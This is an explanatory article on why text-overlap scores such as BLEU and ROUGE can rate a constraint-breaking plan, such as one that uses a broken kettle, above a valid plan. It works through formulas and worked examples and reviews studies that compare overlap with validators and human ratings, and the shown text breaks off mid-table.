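# Why text-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE can favour plans that break the rules of the task, and how to check plans instead

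## Plans, constraints and reference answers

A plan is an ordered list of steps for reaching a goal from a given starting situation. Recipes, travel itineraries, work schedules and laboratory protocols are all plans, and so is the list of commands a household robot follows to clear a table. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, now write all of these on request. Anyone who relies on such plans has to judge them, often by the hundred. A common method is to compare the wording of each generated plan with a reference plan, which a person or a planning program wrote in advance for the same task. This comparison produces a similarity score, a number for how closely the two plans resemble each other. The best-known similarity scores, BLEU and ROUGE, are called overlap scores because they count the words and word sequences that two texts share. Neither tests whether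 the plan would work, so a plan that calls for a broken tool can score higher than a sound plan worded differently from the reference.

### What a planning task consists of

Suppose it is noon and a host wants to serve tomato soup to four guests by one o'clock. The kitchen has a stove, a pot, a knife, a potato masher, onions, oil, stock, tins of tomatoes and a carton of cream. The blender does not work, one guest has a milk allergy, and the host can spend ten euros on anything missing. One plan is to chop the onions, fry them in the pot, open the tins, add the tomatoes and stock, simmer for half an hour, crush the soup with the masher and serve it.

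A resource is anything a step uses, such as the pot, the onions, the ten euros or the hour before lunch. In other tasks, a resource may be a worker or a software function. A constraint is a condition that the plan must meet, such as keeping milk out of the soup.

In *Large Language Models for Planning*, Cao, Men and colleagues (2025) formally define a planning problem as a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T that gives the state resulting from an action, an initial state s₀, and a set of goal states. A plan is a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁. Each action produces the next state, sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ), and the plan solves the problem if the final state sₙ is a goal state. In the kitchen, a state records every object's location and condition, and the goal states are those with soup in four bowls.

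Not every action is possible in every state. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves the transition function undefined wherever an action cannot happen. A step's preconditions are what must be true before it can happen. For example, the tin must be open before the tomatoes can go into the pot. A plan is executable if every step's preconditions hold when the plan reaches that step. The paper defines a valid plan as an executable plan that ends in a goal state.

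That definition does not include constraints because the formal task descriptions already contain them. In one test domain, for example, the planner can assign network traffic to a server only while the server's load is strictly below its capacity. Everyday requests seldom come with such a description, so whoever judges the plan has to check the constraints separately. For these requests, the definition needs a third condition, so that a valid plan is executable, reaches the goal and respects all constraints.

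### Kinds of constraint

The simplest constraints are limits on which objects and actions are available. *PlanGenLLMs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of planning with language models, gives the example of a kitchen that has a stove but no microwave, so a plan for heating a pancake should use the stove. If a robot arm can draw lines but has no command for drawing a star, the plan must build the star out of lines.

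The next kind of constraint concerns preconditions and order. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022), which tested generated plans in a simulated household called VirtualHome, gives the example of an agent that must open the fridge before taking out the milk. If a plan reverses these steps, the milk is there and both actions are allowed, but the order is wrong. *PlanningBench* (2026), which generates planning tasks for testing and training models, has a separate class for constraints that depend on earlier actions or on conditions those actions have triggered. These constraints are hard to check by eye because the step that breaks one may read fine on its own.

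Limits on quantity include budgets, deadlines and capacities. Programs that act through software often also have a cap on the number of calls they may make. Miro-Lopez-Feliu's team allowed 20 calls per solvable task, or three times the length of the shortest valid plan if that was more, and counted a run as failed if it used them up without finishing. In one set-up, a second copy of the model reviewed every proposed action, and each rejection used up a call. With the reviewer, 15% of runs on solvable tasks hit the cap, compared with 0.6% without it. Breaches of these limits can be found only by checking the total, because no single step is at fault.

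A plan can break a prohibition even when every step is physically possible. Wei and colleagues mention a cake for diabetics, which should contain no sugar. If there is sugar in the cupboard, a simulator that checks only whether each step is physically possible would accept a plan that adds it. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) found that adding even one-sentence constraints to four widely used sets of planning tasks consistently halved the performance of four reasoning models.

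User preferences are softer. *U-Define* (2026), a study of how people set rules for planning software, uses the standard distinction between hard constraints, whose violation makes a plan unacceptable, and soft constraints, whose violation only makes it worse. The wording of a request may not show which kind it is. "No cream, please" is a hard constraint if the guest is allergic to cream and a soft one if the guest just finds it heavy. An evaluator has to decide this before counting violations, because otherwise ignoring a preference would count as much as causing an allergic reaction.

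Sometimes no plan can satisfy the constraints, and the right answer is to say so. Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei (2026), in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark*, collected 258 instructions about photographs of real homes and offices and marked 13 of them as infeasible in the scene shown. Language models have been poor at recognising when no valid plan exists. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, which used older models such as GPT-4o, the models said that no plan existed in only 32 of 360 runs on unsolvable tasks.

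### Resemblance, execution and success

It is easy to confuse whether a generated plan resembles the reference plan, whether a person or machine can execute it, and whether it reaches the goal within the constraints. Overlap scores measure only resemblance, and a plan that can be executed may still miss the goal or break a constraint.

A plan can be executable without achieving its goal. Huang and colleagues point this out in the VirtualHome study with the example of a robot that wanders around the house, carrying out every step without completing the task. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu's team asked Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite directly for plans on 40 solvable tasks, 18 of the plans were executable but only 10 reached the goal. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o when it was prompted to reason before answering, with 32 executable plans and 31 that reached the goal, so on those tasks executability alone would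 have given a close estimate of the success rate.

In the opposite case, a plan is right in substance but the executor cannot follow it. A person asked to "take the milk from the fridge and pour a glass" knows to open the door first, but a robot that takes each step literally stops at the closed door. Huang and colleagues raised executability from 18% to 79% by replacing each phrase a model wrote with the closest command that VirtualHome accepts, along with some changes to prompting, but human judges found the resulting plans somewhat less correct.

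Wei and colleagues call executability and correctness "orthogonal", meaning that neither implies the other. This is true if "correct" means that a sensible human reader would approve of the plan. If it means valid in the stricter sense, a correct plan is executable by definition, though an executable plan may still be incorrect. Much of the confusion in reported results is about which meaning applies and whether a person or a machine executes the plan.

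Failures that break a constraint without stopping the plan are the hardest to catch. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) simulates a kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, and tracks contamination. In its central example, a robot slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then prepares salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every step executes, but the salad is unsafe. Another plan leaves out the baking powder, and the mixing and baking steps still execute, but the cake stays flat. Across six models, between 29% and 56% of plans contained at least one such latent failure.

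That range overstates how often a plan runs to completion with a bad result, because many of the same plans also had a step that could not execute. Subtracting the plans with a blocked step from all the faulty ones leaves those with only latent faults, which numbered 13 of 100 for GPT-5.4, 17 of 100 for Gemini 3 Flash and 4 of 100 for Claude Opus 4.6. A check of preconditions alone would have approved these plans.

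### Where BLEU and ROUGE came from

BLEU was introduced in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE in 2004 for automatic summarisation. Both compare a machine's text with text that people wrote, and were meant to stand in for human judges, who are slow and expensive. According to *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), the working assumption is that output more similar to the human text is better. The inventors tested this assumption by correlating scores with human ratings, using Chinese-to-English translations for BLEU and summaries from evaluation campaigns held between 2001 and 2003 for ROUGE.

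Both tests checked whether systems that people rated higher overall also got higher overall scores. They did not check whether the score could pick out the better of two individual sentences, which a measure can do badly even if it ranks systems tolerably well.

Comparing word overlap with a reference was reasonable for translation, because the source sentence fixes the meaning and competent translators tend to use many of the same words, especially names, numbers and technical terms. A poor system's garbled output shares fewer of these words. Chance differences in wording partly cancel out over thousands of sentences. Summaries allow more freedom, but the source document still limits what a good one can contain.

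Even in translation and summarisation, the tasks they were designed for, overlap scores matched human judgements only loosely. A faithful paraphrase gets a low score because its words differ from the reference. Oliva and colleagues also report findings that overlap scores identify bad systems better than they separate middling from good ones, and that studies of ROUGE disagree on which variant best matches human judges. Translation researchers now have better tools, such as models trained to predict human ratings. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), scores from these models agreed with human judges much better than BLEU did. BLEU was close to random for translations from Spanish into Esperanto and moderately informative in the other direction.

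### How the scores reached plans

Researchers use overlap scores mostly because they are convenient. The scores are easy to program, take almost no computing time and work on any pair of texts. Checking whether a plan works requires a model of the world that specifies which objects exist, what each action needs and what it changes. For many tasks, nobody has built one. For instance, the photographs that Pourasghari and colleagues collected show real rooms, and there is no simulator of those rooms for testing a plan.

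Human judges are the obvious alternative, but they cost too much to use on more than small samples. Huang and colleagues used human judges for their main methods and a similarity score for the remaining comparisons. They called the score a proxy for human evaluation, which they could not scale up, and warned that it measured correctness imperfectly.

*RoboInter* (2026), a collection of data and models for robots that handle objects, still scores generated planning answers by averaging four versions of BLEU. On its basic planning task, its own models score between 61 and 65, while the general-purpose models score below 30. Some of that gap may reflect real planning skill, but a model trained on a dataset also picks up the dataset's phrasing. Both raise the BLEU score, so the score alone can't show how much each contributes.

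*Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025) follows the standard protocol of RoboVQA, a set of questions about robot tasks, and compares systems by BLEU there too. Its model leads a rival by 55.6 to 55.1 on the version of BLEU that counts matching sequences of up to four words, and the paper takes the strong scores as a sign of grounded reasoning and planning. A half-point lead in shared wording is weak evidence for that. *X-Planner* (2026), another robot-planning paper, uses a similarity score that compares meanings rather than exact words, but is more careful and warns readers not to interpret the score as a rate of task success.

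### One meaning, many plans

Comparing a plan with a reference is harder to justify than comparing a translation with one. Acceptable translations express the same meaning in different words, so a reference translation is at least a sample of the right answer. But a goal can have many valid plans that differ in what they do. The host could roast the tomatoes in an oven, if there is one, or walk to the shop and spend the ten euros on ready-made soup without milk. Either plan might be valid, and neither has much in common with the recipe that starts with chopping onions.

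People write quite different plans for the same task. Huang and colleagues compared programs that different people had written for the same household task. They took the longest series of steps that appeared in both programs in the same order, not necessarily side by side, and divided its length by that of the longer program. Identical programs would score 1, but the highest score they found was 0.489. A system that planned as well as a person could therefore score below 0.5 against another person's plan. Most tasks in the collection had only one human-written program to compare with.

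Using more reference plans helps a little. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) takes five of the most efficient plans for each problem and compares the generated plan with whichever is structurally closest. It checks executability separately by running every plan through a validator, a program that applies the steps one by one and reports whether they work. Five plans may cover a small puzzle fairly well, but not an everyday task such as planning lunch, which has too many acceptable answers.

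Overlap scores can also make the opposite error, giving a high score to a bad plan because it differs only slightly from the reference. If the host's plan says "blender" instead of "masher", every other word still matches, but the step cannot be carried out in a kitchen where the blender does not work. If the plan adds "stir in the cream", it remains executable, but one guest can no longer eat the soup. A wrong word in a translation can be serious too, especially a dropped "not", but the sentences around it are usually still usable. In a plan, later steps depend on the state left by earlier ones, so one failed step can make the rest useless.

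Small changes can also break computer code, and researchers have tested overlap scores on it. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2023 study of generated code in which the four-word versions of BLEU and ROUGE failed to estimate whether the code was correct. Two cruder measures, exact match with the reference and the number of single edits separating the output from it, agreed best with human evaluation. A program identical to a correct one is also correct, and a plan identical to a valid reference is valid if the starting situation and the constraints are the same. A near match may still be wrong, because the few words that differ may name the broken blender.

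## How BLEU and ROUGE score a plan: a calculation by hand

How much one wrong word lowers an overlap score depends on how the score counts matches. BLEU and ROUGE both use n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. The instruction "put the saucepan on the stove" contains six 1-grams (single words), five 2-grams ("put the", "the saucepan" and so on), four 3-grams and three 4-grams. In general, a text of L words contains L − n + 1 n-grams.

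### The BLEU formula

Let c be the number of words in the generated plan and r the number in the reference plan. For every distinct n-gram in the generated plan, count how often it occurs there and how often it occurs in the reference, and keep the smaller number. The sum of these smaller numbers is mₙ, the count of matched n-grams. The clipped n-gram precision pₙ is the share of the generated plan's n-grams that match:

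pₙ = mₙ / (c − n + 1)

"Clipped" means keeping the smaller count. Without clipping, a text could score well by repeating one common word. The documentation of NLTK, a Python library for processing language, gives the standard example of an output that repeats "the" seven times, scored against the reference "the cat is on the mat". All seven words occur in the reference, but "the" appears there only twice, so the clipped precision is 2/7 instead of 1.

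BLEU-4, the usual version, takes n from 1 to 4 and combines the four precisions by their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. Precision alone would favour very short plans. "Turn on the stove" might match a long reference perfectly and still be only a fragment of a plan. BLEU therefore multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty, BP, where e is the constant 2.718…:

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

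BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The result lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. The four-word fragment, scored against a 26-word reference, has a brevity penalty of e^(1 − 26/4), or about 0.004, so its score is also about 0.004 despite its perfect precision.

### The ROUGE formulas

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 use the same matched counts, m₁ and m₂, but divide them by the length of each text in turn. Precision is the share of the generated plan's n-grams that match, and recall is the share of the reference plan's n-grams that match:

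precision = mₙ / (c − n + 1), recall = mₙ / (r − n + 1)

The two combine into an F1 value, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2mₙ / [(c − n + 1) + (r − n + 1)]

The "RO" in ROUGE stands for "recall-oriented", but recall alone would be a poor measure for plans because it doesn't penalise added steps. A plan that copied the whole reference and then added "stir in the cream" would have a recall of 1. Recent papers mostly use F1, including *Beyond Imitation* (2026), on peer reviews written with language models, and *CrisiLangs* (2026), on crisis warnings in several languages. All ROUGE scores below are F1 values.

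ROUGE-L drops the requirement that matching words stand side by side. It looks for the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. If that series has ℓ words, then:

precision = ℓ / c, recall = ℓ / r, F1 = 2ℓ / (c + r)

*Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using Longest Common Subsequence* (Lin and Och, 2004) uses a weight β to balance recall and precision, and setting β to 1 gives this F1. To find ℓ, a program fills in a table T, where T(i, j) is the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i words of one text and the first j words of the other, so the last cell holds ℓ. If word i and word j are the same, T(i, j) = T(i − 1, j − 1) + 1. Otherwise, T(i, j) is the larger of T(i − 1, j) and T(i, j − 1).

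### The kettle and the saucepan

Suppose the task is to boil water for tea. The kettle is broken, but there is a saucepan and a working stove. The reference plan has 26 words, without punctuation to keep the counting simple:

> fill the saucepan with water put the saucepan on the stove turn on the stove wait until the water boils pour the water into the cup

Plan A is the same text with "kettle" in place of "saucepan" both times:

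> fill the kettle with water put the kettle on the stove turn on the stove wait until the water boils pour the water into the cup

Plan B, with 18 words, uses only what is available:

> pour water into the saucepan and heat it on the stove until it boils then fill the cup

Plan B is valid and plan A fails at its first step. These are their matched n-grams, out of the total in each plan:

| | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams |
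|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 24/26 | 21/25 | 18/24 | 16/23 |
| Plan B | 13/18 | 7/17 | 2/16 | 0/15 |

In plan A, an n-gram fails to match only if it contains the word "kettle". Each "kettle" is part of two 2-grams and three 3-grams, so four 2-grams and six 3-grams fail to match. The second "kettle" is also part of four 4-grams, but the first is part of only three because it is the third word of the plan, so seven of the 23 fail to match. The product of the four precisions is 0.405, and its fourth root is 0.80. Both texts have 26 words, so the brevity penalty is 1 and BLEU-4 is 0.80.

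Equal length also makes precision and recall the same, so ROUGE-1 is 24/26, or 0.92, and ROUGE-2 is 21/25, or 0.84. The longest common subsequence leaves out only the two kettles, so ROUGE-L is also 24/26, or 0.92.

Thirteen of plan B's 18 words match. The exceptions are "and", "heat", "then" and both uses of "it". The matching 2-grams are "water into", "into the", "the saucepan", "on the", "the stove", "fill the" and "the cup". Only two 3-grams match, "water into the" and "on the stove", and no 4-gram does, so p₄ is zero. BLEU-4 depends on the product of the four precisions, so it is also zero, regardless of the brevity penalty, which is e^(1 − 26/18), or 0.64.

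Plan B does better on ROUGE. ROUGE-1 is 2 × 13 / (18 + 26), or 0.59, and ROUGE-2 is 2 × 7 / (17 + 25), or 0.33. The longest common subsequence is "water the saucepan on the stove until boils the cup", which has ten words, so ROUGE-L is 20/44, or 0.45. The only other shared words are "pour", "into" and "fill". Plan B starts by pouring and ends by filling, while the reference does the reverse, so including any of these words would force out more words than it added.

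Plan A therefore scores higher on all four measures, by at least 0.33. The difference comes entirely from wording. If plan A had said "pan" instead of "kettle", it would have been a good plan with the same four scores, because n-grams containing "pan" also fail to match.

Overlap scores do not always rank the broken plan higher. A valid plan worded more like the reference than plan A would score higher. The invalid plan scores higher when its wording is closer to the reference than the valid plan's, and the wording of a plan written independently usually differs a lot from the reference. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), another paper on peer review, notes that exact four-word matches are rare between texts written independently. *WILSON* (2026), which generates descriptions of tissue samples, reports BLEU-4 but warns that it measures mimicry of wording rather than correct diagnosis,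 and that it is close to zero on long texts with a single reference unless the wording is nearly copied.

### What smoothing does to the zero

When a valid plan scores exactly zero, this is partly because BLEU is being used on a single text. Its inventors meant it for whole test sets, where the program adds up the matched n-grams, total n-grams and text lengths over all texts before dividing. At least one text in the set nearly always has a matching 4-gram, so the pooled score is rarely zero. If plans A and B formed a test set of two, the pooled precisions would be 37/44, 28/42, 20/40 and 16/38, the brevity penalty would be 0.83, and BLEU-4 would be 0.49. That score does not show that one of the two plans cannot work.

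To score single texts, programs use smoothing, which replaces a zero count with a small number. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares seven smoothing methods. The simplest replaces a matched count of 0 with 0.1. For plan B, this changes 0/15 to 0.1/15 and gives a BLEU-4 score of 0.08. A second method adds 1 to both the matched count and the total for 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams, which gives 0.16. A third replaces the first zero count with 1/2, the next with 1/4 and so on, which gives 0.12. With the settings Chen and Cherry used, the other four methods also give plan B a score below 0.17.

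Smoothing barely changes the score of plan A, which has no zeros. The score stays at 0.80 under the first and third methods and rises to 0.81 under the second. The gap between the plans shrinks a little, but plan A still scores higher. Removing the brevity penalty as well would raise plan B's score only from 0.12 to 0.19 under the third method.

Chen and Cherry also tested how often BLEU ranked pairs of translations the same way as human judges, with and without smoothing. They counted a tied BLEU score as half right, so guessing would give 50%. For translations into English, unsmoothed BLEU matched the judges' ranking on about 58% of pairs, and the best of the seven smoothing methods matched it on about 62%. Smoothing is worth using on single texts, though the gain is small.

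Whether plan B scores zero can depend on the program. NLTK applies no smoothing unless the user asks for it, so it returns 0. Another common program, sacrebleu, uses the third method by default (in *bleu.py*), so it returns 0.12, printed as 12. Two papers could therefore report 0 and 12 for the same plan and call both figures BLEU-4. *CrisiLangs* lists the name and version number of each program it used, which makes BLEU figures for plans much easier to compare.

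### Why longer plans hide the fault better

The tea plan is short, so two wrong words are a noticeable share of it. For longer plans, a general formula is easy to derive. Take a reference plan of L words and change k of them to words that match nothing in the reference. Assume that the changed words are at least four words apart and at least three words away from either end. Each changed word is then part of exactly n n-grams, and no n-gram contains two changed words. Of the L − n + 1 n-grams, nk fail to match, which gives:

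pₙ = (L − n + 1 − nk) / (L − n + 1)

If changed words are closer together or nearer the ends, they break fewer n-gram matches, as the first "kettle" did in plan A. The formula therefore gives the lowest precision that k substitutions can cause.

For a 200-word plan with one use of a forbidden resource (L = 200, k = 1), the 1- to 4-gram precisions are 199/200, 197/199, 195/198 and 193/197. BLEU-4 is their geometric mean, 0.987, because the length has not changed. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 0.995, and ROUGE-2 is 0.990. With the same single error, BLEU-4 is 0.89 for a plan of 25 words, 0.95 for 50 words and 0.97 for 100 words.

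When L is much larger than k, each pₙ is close to 1 − nk/L. The average of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, so BLEU-4 is roughly 1 − 2.5k/L. Doubling the length of the plan with the same k therefore cuts the loss in score by about half. The harm doesn't shrink in the same way, because a wrong word that adds nuts is as dangerous to someone with a nut allergy in a forty-step menu as in a five-step recipe.

This dilution only works when there are few mentions. If a 200-word plan names the broken tool ten times, BLEU-4 falls to 0.87. But harmless rewording lowers the score just as much per word. If a valid 200-word plan replaces every tenth word of the reference with a synonym, such as "pan" for "saucepan" or "start" for "begin", those 20 substitutions lower BLEU-4 to 0.74. The valid plan therefore scores lower than both the plan that names a broken tool ten times and a plan that uses a forbidden ingredient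 once, which gets 0.987.

Setting a pass mark would not easily fix the score. To reject a plan with one forbidden word in 200, the pass mark would have to be above 0.987, which would also reject nearly every plan that was not a copy of the reference.

### Other faults that cost little

A forbidden resource is only one way for a plan to be wrong and still resemble its reference. Several others show up in small edits to the tea plan:

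| Plan | Valid? | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, with the broken kettle | no | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Reference, but pouring before the water boils | no | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Reference, but turning on the stove before putting the saucepan on it | yes | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Reference without "turn on the stove" | no | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
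| Plan B | yes | 0 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

If a plan **swaps two steps** and says "pour the water into the cup" before "wait until the water boils", the result is a cup of cold water. ROUGE-1 is still a perfect 1.00 because every word is still there. The only n-grams that don't match the reference are those that span the two new joins between steps, so the precisions for 1-grams to 4-grams are 26/26, 23/25, 20/24 and 17/23.

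Turning on the stove before putting the saucepan on it is harmless, but it also creates two new joins, so the two swaps have the same BLEU-4, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores. Their ROUGE-L scores differ only because the steps differ in length. When two steps change places, the longest common subsequence here leaves out the shorter one, which has five words in the harmful swap and four in the harmless one.

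Lin and Och describe the same weakness in single sentences. Their reference is "police killed the gunman". The outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share three words and one 2-gram with it, so a version of BLEU that stops at 2-grams gives them equal scores, even though the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.50, and Lin and Och present this distinction as one of its advantages.

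How far that advantage carries over to plans depends on which version of ROUGE-L is used. Google's *ROUGE score*, a widely used program, offers two. rougeL ignores line breaks and treats the plan as one long series of words, while rougeLsum compares each line of the reference with each line of the output and combines the matches. If a plan has one step per line, as most generated plans do, rougeLsum matches every step wherever it appears, so any reordering of the reference steps scores 1.00, including one that starts by pouring the water.

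If a plan omits "turn on the stove", the water never boils. Yet every n-gram in the shortened plan still matches, because "on the stove" comes just before "wait" in both the plan and the reference. All four precisions are 1, and only the brevity penalty for having 22 words instead of 26 lowers BLEU-4 to 0.83. In a 200-word plan, omitting a four-word step would typically leave BLEU-4 at about 0.97. The penalty depends only on total length, so a plan that skips a vital step can avoid it by being wordier elsewhere, though any extra words that don't match will reduce precision.

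BLEU and ROUGE don't measure how far a quantity is from the correct one. If the reference is "bake the chicken for 40 minutes", changing "40" to "4" leaves the chicken undercooked, while changing it to "45" adds only five minutes. Both changes replace one word, so they lower the scores equally. In a 200-word plan, either one leaves BLEU-4 at 0.987. The same is true of doses, temperatures, prices and dates, which are often the subject of a plan's constraints.

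Deleting "not" from "check that the wire is not live before touching it" reverses the instruction, but the remaining words all match the original in the same order, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 18/19, or 0.95. BLEU also changes little in a long plan. Deleting one word from the middle creates n − 1 new n-grams that span the gap and leaves the plan one word short. For a 200-word plan, the precisions for n = 1 to 4 are 199/199, 197/198, 195/197 and 193/196, and the brevity penalty is 0.995. BLEU-4 is therefore 0.987, almost exactly the same as after a single substitution.

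**The reference plan can itself break the constraint.** Suppose someone wrote the reference while the kettle still worked, and it says "fill the kettle with water" and "put the kettle on the stove". Plan A now matches it exactly and scores 1.0 on every measure. The saucepan plan, which was the reference before, gets plan A's old scores, 0.80 on BLEU-4 and 0.92 on ROUGE-1. This is worse than the other faults, since even an exact match no longer guarantees a valid plan. It can happen when an evaluator adds a constraint to an old set of tasks without rewriting the references, or when one standard recipe serves as the reference for many requests and only some of them mention an allergy.

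### What more reference plans cure

The usual remedy for a narrow reference is to collect several references. *Beyond Imitation* describes the common rule for ROUGE, which is to score the generated plan against each reference and keep the highest score. BLEU pools the references instead. It counts an n-gram as matched if it occurs in any reference, up to the largest number of times it occurs in a single one, and its brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the generated plan.

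A second reference can help a valid plan a great deal. Add this one to the tea task:

> pour water into the saucepan and heat it on the stove when it boils fill the cup

The added reference differs from plan B only in using "when" instead of "until" and leaving out "then". With it, plan B's precisions rise to 17/18, 13/17, 10/16 and 8/15, the brevity penalty disappears, and BLEU-4 goes from 0 to 0.70. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rise to 0.91 and ROUGE-2 to 0.79. Extra references therefore remove much of the unfairness to plans that use other words or another method.

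Plan A, with the broken kettle, still scores 0.80, 0.92, 0.84 and 0.92, so it stays ahead on all four measures even though one reference is now almost a copy of plan B. Adding references can lift a good plan's score above a bad plan's, but under ROUGE it can never lower the bad plan's score, because the program keeps the maximum. Under BLEU the matched counts can't fall either, and only a change in the brevity penalty can lower the score.

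Adding reference plans cannot raise the score of every good plan, because there are too many good plans to collect. Five steps that can happen in any order allow 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 valid orders, and different wording or tools allow more plans.

Pooling n-grams from several references can also give a perfect score to an unsafe plan that combines parts of two sensible references. Suppose the references for heating water are "fill the saucepan with water put it on the stove" and "fill the mug with water put it in the microwave". The generated plan is "fill the saucepan with water put it in the microwave", which puts a metal pan in a microwave. Its first half comes from one reference and its second half from the other, and "with water put it" occurs in both, so every n-gram up to length four has a match. Sacrebleu pools n-grams this way, so the plan's BLEU-4 score is 1.0.

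ROUGE compares the plan with one reference at a time, so the plan scores 0.90 on ROUGE-1 and 0.78 on ROUGE-2. These scores are more appropriate than a perfect score, but still high for a plan that could start a fire. Scoring a plan against each reference separately and keeping the best result is safer, with BLEU as well as ROUGE.

Adding more references doesn't fix outdated ones either. If one plan in the set still uses the kettle, a copy of it scores 1.0 no matter how many saucepan plans the set also contains. Whoever adds a constraint has to check every reference against it and remove or rewrite those that break it.

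## What studies found when they measured overlap and correctness together

Hand-made examples show that an invalid plan can outscore a valid one. To find out how often this happens with plans that models write, researchers have to score the same output both for overlap with a reference and with a check that ignores the reference's wording, such as a validator, a human judge or a set of tests. Most of the studies below used models that are now years out of date, so their success rates don't reflect current models. Their findings on how overlap relates to correctness have aged less, because the formulas for BLEU and ROUGE have stayed the same.

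### Puzzle plans and a validator

Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues (2022), in *Plansformer*, trained a language model on four puzzles that often serve as tests for planning programs. Blocksworld is about restacking blocks, and Towers of Hanoi about moving disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Grippers, robots carry balls between rooms, and in Driverlog, drivers deliver packages by truck. A conventional planning program, Fast Downward, wrote a shortest plan for each of 18,000 problems per puzzle. For each puzzle, the team trained a copy of CodeT5, a model for program code, on 14,400 problems and kept 3,600 for testing. They compared every generated plan with Fast Downward's by ROUGE-L and BLEU, and ran it through a validator called VAL. These are the averages over the four puzzles:

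| Model | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer | 0.93 | 0.89 | 83.64% |
| Codex | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.15% |
| CodeT5 without the extra training | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.60% |
| T5 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.25% |
| GPT-2 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0% |

Plansformer scored highest on every measure, but among the other models, higher overlap did not always mean more valid plans. Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, had about two thirds of Plansformer's ROUGE-L score but produced only about 22 valid plans in 14,400. CodeT5 without the extra training produced about 86, even though its ROUGE-L score was little more than half of Codex's and its BLEU score was close to zero.

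Some of Codex's plans may have failed because of their format. VAL reads commands in a fixed notation, so it rejects a sound plan that contains a line of commentary or a misspelt command. Pallagani and colleagues sorted invalid plans into "incomplete/wrong", where the actions are partly in a correct order, and "failed", where the plan consists entirely of action sequences that the puzzle forbids. Neither group is meant for correct plans in the wrong notation. The grouping is also a poor guide to how close a plan came to working, since all of Codex's invalid plans were classed as "failed" and all of GPT-2's were put in the milder group, although GPT-2's output had almost nothing in common with the references.

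Codex's ROUGE-L recall was 0.72 and its precision 0.52, so its outputs were roughly 1.4 times as long as the references. The extra length could be wrong steps or stray text, and either would make the plan invalid. Formatting probably doesn't explain all the failures. An earlier study translated GPT-3's English answers into legal commands before checking them, and only 0.6% of its plans were valid on a similar set of Blocksworld problems. Codex most likely planned badly too, but these figures don't show how much bad planning and formatting each contributed.

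The same paper contains evidence in favour of overlap. These are the results for the four trained models, each on its own puzzle:

| Puzzle | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Valid plans | Valid and shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0.98 | 0.90 | 90.04% | 88.44% |
| Towers of Hanoi | 0.97 | 0.95 | 84.97% | 82.58% |
| Grippers | 0.94 | 0.92 | 82.97% | 69.47% |
| Driverlog | 0.82 | 0.79 | 76.56% | 52.61% |

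Ranking the four puzzles by ROUGE-L gives the same order as ranking them by validity. Ranking them by BLEU does not, because Blocksworld comes third. Four items would match in order by chance 1 time in 24, so the ROUGE-L result is only suggestive. It also compares four puzzles, whereas someone choosing a planner wants to compare several models on one puzzle.

Part of the agreement may be accidental. In Driverlog, 24% of the plans were valid but longer than the shortest plan. The reference is always a shortest plan, so these plans lose points for differing from it. Driverlog's low ROUGE-L score therefore reflects these valid plans as well as invalid ones. In Blocksworld, fewer than 2% of the plans were valid but longer than necessary. The model had learned to write what Fast Downward writes, and when a model imitates a reliable planner that closely, similarity to the planner's output is a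 fair indicator of validity.

Pallagani and colleagues wrote that BLEU and ROUGE have "no direct intuition in automated planning" and gave Codex's result as their reason for testing the plans as well as the text.

### Everyday plans and human ratings

In *PLASMA*, Brahman, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2023) trained small models on plans from a larger one. The goals included "see a movie" and "put on baseball jersey", for which nobody has a validator. People rated the small models' plans for 250 goals, giving each plan one to five points for coverage of the necessary steps, for order and for overall quality. The researchers separately computed BLEU against plans that people had written for the same kind of goal.

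The correlation between BLEU and the ratings was 0.077 for coverage, 0.059 for order and 0.056 for overall quality. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line relation with BLEU accounts for less than 1% of the variation in each rating.

The paper does not state whether these correlations compare single plans or the averages of whole systems. Its tables list BLEU and average ratings for 16 systems, though, so the second figure is easy to compute. Across the 16 systems, the correlation between BLEU and overall quality is about −0.10. A few of them show why it is so low:

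| System | BLEU | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci, no example plans | 4.98 | 4.84 |
| Davinci, a few example plans | 10.27 | 4.90 |
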